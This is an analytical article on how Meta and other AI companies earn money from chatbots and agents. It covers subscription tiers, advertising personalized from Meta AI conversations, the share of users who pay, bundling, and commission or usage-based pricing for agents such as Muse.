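Meta's other revenue rose 59 percent in the third quarter from $690 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. Advertising revenue grew more slowly, at 26 percent, but that added about $13 billion, more than 30 times the increase in other revenue.

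Capital spending, mostly on data centers and the equipment in them, is growing faster than either. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). It spent about $86 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three. In the third quarter, Meta's capital spending was $2.1 billion more than its operations brought in.

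On the October call, Zuckerberg described subscriptions as one of several ways to earn money from Muse, Meta's agent. Most people would use Muse for free, and merchants would pay Meta a commission on what the agent bought from them. Businesses would subscribe, and so would people who needed the best models or a lot of tokens. Zuckerberg also expected subscriptions to grow as more people bought Meta's glasses, which the company doesn't price to make a large profit on the hardware.

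In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said the company would offer more Meta One tiers and pricing options as demand grew.

### What 15 million subscriptions could bring in

If all 15 million subscriptions and trials Meta had in September were paid at $7.99 a month, they would bring in about $1.44 billion a year. That is roughly 0.6 percent of Meta's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $258 billion a year, and would cover less than four days of its capital spending. If every customer paid through Apple and was in the first year of a subscription, Meta would keep about $1 billion of that before tax.

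Meta's accounts suggest that even this estimate is too high. At $7.99 a month each, 15 million subscriptions would have earned $360 million in a quarter. Other revenue rose by only about $90 million between the second quarter and the third, and some of that increase probably came from WhatsApp messaging fees. Many people subscribed partway through the quarter, but even an average of 7.5 million subscriptions would have earned $180 million.

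Some subscribers were already paying in the second quarter, so the $90 million doesn't include everything Meta One earned. The figure would be consistent with a subscriber total made up mostly of free trials and cheap app plans.

Revenue could also be higher than in the illustration. Some customers pay $19.99 for Premium or up to $499 for a business plan, and Meta has had more than two months to add subscribers since it gave the figure. Muse's $20 and $100 plans would add more revenue.

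Social Media Today separately estimated that about 35 million people had signed up for Meta Verified, the older subscription for a verified badge, and that they brought in about $2 billion a year. This is a rough guess, because the site inferred it from Meta's quarterly results, which mix subscriptions with messaging fees. If it is right, Meta Verified alone would provide almost half of other revenue at the current rate.

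Subscriptions would have to earn about $12.9 billion a year to equal 5 percent of Meta's current revenue. The table shows how many subscribers that would take at different prices, before commissions, and compares those numbers with the 3.64 billion daily users Veiga reported for the third quarter.

| If everyone paid for | Price per month | Subscribers needed | Share of daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
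| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | 360 million | 9.9% |
| Meta One Core | $7.99 | 135 million | 3.7% |
| Meta One Premium | $19.99 | 54 million | 1.5% |
| Muse Maximum | $100 | 11 million | 0.3% |

At Core's price, Meta would need more subscribers than OpenAI's total of just over 100 million paying customers. One percent more advertising revenue would bring in $2.5 billion a year, more than the 15 million subscriptions in the illustration would.

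Meta says AI is already producing improvements of that kind. On the July call, chief financial officer Susan Li said a group of changes to Meta's advertising models had increased ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3 percent and conversions, meaning purchases and other actions advertisers want, by 15.7 percent. Revenue doesn't necessarily rise by the same percentages, but these gains help explain why Meta can justify spending heavily on AI while its subscriptions earn so little.

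### How a free chatbot can earn money

A chatbot company can show ads next to its answers, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. These ads reach people while they are asking about something they may want to buy. But many conversations, such as requests for help with homework, give advertisers little to sell.

Meta can also choose ads for people based on what they tell its chatbot, without showing any ads in the chatbot itself. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking can later see ads for boots on Instagram, where Meta already has plenty of advertising space.

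Third, AI may get people to spend more time in the apps, where they see more ads. In July Zuckerberg said Meta's image and video models would provide a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". A person who makes a video with Meta AI and posts it on Instagram gives Meta something to show other people between ads. Meta therefore has a reason to keep some image and video generation free, even though it is expensive.

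Zuckerberg said in July that Meta AI's daily users had risen by 60 percent since Meta rebuilt it around Muse Spark, and in October that time per person had doubled since April. But neither figure shows that the chatbot increased time spent on Instagram or Facebook. Li attributed most of Instagram's growth in time spent to better recommendations of posts and videos.

The extra advertising revenue also has to exceed the extra computing cost. Meta earns about $5.80 a month in advertising for each daily user. At the prices Meta charges developers, a chat of twenty exchanges costs between 4 and 15 cents, depending on how much earlier computation the system can reuse. Ten such chats a month would cost 40 cents to $1.50, so advertising revenue from that user would have to rise by 7 to 26 percent to cover them.

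Advertising can cover the cost of a free chatbot more easily in the United States, where Zuckerberg said each user brings in hundreds of dollars a year. At $200 a year, a 2 to 9 percent increase in revenue per user would cover the computing costs estimated from Meta's developer prices. Meta's actual costs may be lower, but a free chatbot still best suits markets where advertising earns the most per user.

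### Which conversations Meta uses for ads

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize the posts and ads they see. The policy took effect on 16 December that year and covers typed and spoken conversations. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as religion, politics, health or sexual orientation to choose ads. At first it left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

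People can change their general ad preferences, but when Meta announced the policy it offered no setting to exclude all their Meta AI conversations. Meta said it wouldn't use WhatsApp conversations with Meta AI to personalize its other apps unless the person had linked WhatsApp in Accounts Center. Meta One subscribers face a trade-off, because they must link their accounts there to share one AI allowance across those accounts.

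Meta has since added an incognito mode to Meta AI in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Zuckerberg said that even Meta can't see those conversations. If so, Meta can't use them for ads.

Meta separately promises to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that this is a policy rather than a technical barrier, since Meta could still read what happens in a user's workspace. Meta promised a confidential version that would prevent such access, and Zuckerberg said in October that it was coming soon.

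Zuckerberg also described an exception on the October call, saying that people could choose to connect Muse to Meta's other apps to improve the content and ads they see there. Meta has good reason to make this optional, because Muse can read email and spend money, and many people might refuse to give it that access if they thought it would affect their ads.

### How many people pay for AI

The best recent evidence on what share of users pay comes from the companies' own totals, but the companies count users differently. The table also gives a rough estimate of each service's subscription revenue per user, including users who don't pay.

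| Service | Paying share | How to read the share | Revenue per user per month | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.3% | Paying customers, including businesses, among weekly users | Up to $1.67, if they pay $20 on average | December |
| Grok | 1.6% to 5.4% | SuperGrok subscribers alone, or with all X subscribers, among Grok's monthly users | About $0.71, including X subscriptions | February to May |
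| Doubao | 0.3% to 3% | Morgan Stanley's assumptions about monthly users | $0.02 to $0.24 | Around the June launch |
| Meta's apps | At most about 0.4% | Subscriptions and trials of all kinds among daily users | $0.03, in the illustration above | September |

ChatGPT has the highest share of paying users, partly because OpenAI counts its users by the week. If it had 1.5 billion monthly users, for example, the share would be 6.7 percent. The $20 average is also uncertain, since OpenAI hasn't said how many customers each plan has.

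Meta's $5.80 in monthly advertising revenue per daily user is more than three times the estimated revenue per user from ChatGPT subscriptions. The two groups of users aren't directly comparable, because someone who opens Instagram every day probably gives Meta more chances to earn money than someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week gives OpenAI. Still, the gap is large enough to explain why OpenAI would want advertising as well as subscriptions.

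### Are prices settling at common levels?

Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI charge about $8 for their entry plans. Meta, OpenAI and Google charge about $20 for their standard plans, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI have plans at about $100 and $200. Meta also set prices of $20 and $100 for Muse, although Muse is an agent and therefore a different product. ChatGPT Plus is the best evidence that these prices last, because it still costs what it did in 2023.

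But the amount customers get for these prices is still changing. In the autumn, OpenAI temporarily halved the allowance on its $200 plan, which doubled the effective price for customers who used all of it.

Not all advertised prices have settled. Google cut its American entry plan from $7.99 to $4.99, and SpaceXSI has no plan between $8 and $30. But companies seem to be converging on a few familiar monthly prices while still competing on models, features and allowances, which customers find much harder to compare.

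### Will advertising pay for most users?

About 1.1 billion of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users don't pay. Even if the number of paying customers doubled, about a billion people would still use it for free, so OpenAI needs another way to cover the cost of serving them. In 2026 it turned to ads, which it also shows to Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month.

Meta has the second-largest advertising business, after Google, among the companies that sell these plans, and it can easily afford to give most people a free chatbot. But its results don't show that the chatbot pays for itself. Meta earned most of this advertising money before many people used Meta AI, and it doesn't report how much more it earns because of their conversations.

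Doubao has a huge audience, but LatePost estimated in May that the chatbot cost more than ten times as much to run as it earned. ByteDance could presumably earn more by adding advertising, but it would need a lot of it to close that gap.

Advertising is more likely to cover the cost of short text chats than of long agent tasks. Each additional step an agent takes costs money, but the user may not be watching the screen to see an ad. The split between ad-supported and paid use could therefore depend as much on the task as on the user. The same person might use a free chatbot for questions and pay for long jobs.

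### Will people mainly buy AI in bundles?

Google, Meta and SpaceXSI all bundle AI with other products. Google probably has the strongest case for bundling, because it can add Gemini to storage that people already need. Its 2 TB customers got an AI plan without having to decide whether a chatbot was worth paying for. Bundling matters for Meta too, because most Americans who have heard of Meta AI have never tried it but may still want a feature in Instagram or WhatsApp.

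OpenAI is the main counterexample. It has more than 100 million paying customers without a social network, a video service or a large storage business to attract them. ChatGPT Plus combines a chatbot with agents for programming and office work, but these are all AI products, so many people are evidently willing to pay for AI alone.

ByteDance chose not to add Douyin benefits to its Doubao plans, and Meta likewise sells Muse outside Meta One. Bundles may be most useful for selling a small AI allowance to people who aren't sure they want one. They are less suitable for expensive agents, because a heavy user's computing can easily cost more than the whole bundle.

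### Will the money come from agents charged by use?

A company can charge for the computing an agent uses, the purchases it makes or the results it achieves. Customers who pay for computing also pay for the tokens an agent wastes on failed attempts. With the other two methods, the company bears that cost and has to recover it from the tasks that succeed.

Meta plans to charge for business agents through subscriptions and prices based on volume. Zuckerberg said in July that more than 1 million businesses used Meta's agents each week to talk to customers or complete sales. He expected that, over time, more of these products would work like Meta's ads, where "businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them".

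Muse could earn commissions from shopping. By late October, about a quarter of the people who had set it up used it on any given day, and more than a quarter of users did something related to shopping. Their average order was over $200. At a hypothetical 5 percent commission, two $200 orders a month would earn Meta as much as a $20 Muse subscription.

Zuckerberg expects Muse to eventually earn more per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). In the Chinese translation of the call, the comparison covers revenue from Muse users across all of Meta's apps, so part of the increase might still come from advertising.

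The other companies' paid plans offer some support for charging by use. Google, OpenAI and SpaceXSI sell extra credits to people who exceed their allowances, and OpenAI now measures the shared allowance for ChatGPT and its programming agent in tokens. Doubao's main paid feature is an agent for office work.

Individuals still mostly pay a fixed monthly price. They may prefer to know their bill in advance, especially since they can't easily predict how many tokens a task will take. The Plus subscriber who used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes didn't receive a larger bill. Credits also put most of the risk of a slow or failed task on the customer.

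Commissions avoid that problem, but merchants have to accept purchases by agents and be willing to pay commissions on them. Analysts asked about this on the October call, and Meta is working with other companies on an open standard for agents to deal with one another. Muse also uses so much computing that Meta has delayed a full worldwide release. The company hopes to make it at least ten times as efficient within a year and highly profitable within several years. According to 东方财富网's summary of the call, Meta's AI businesses might start to add revenue in 2027, but large-scale sales would take longer.
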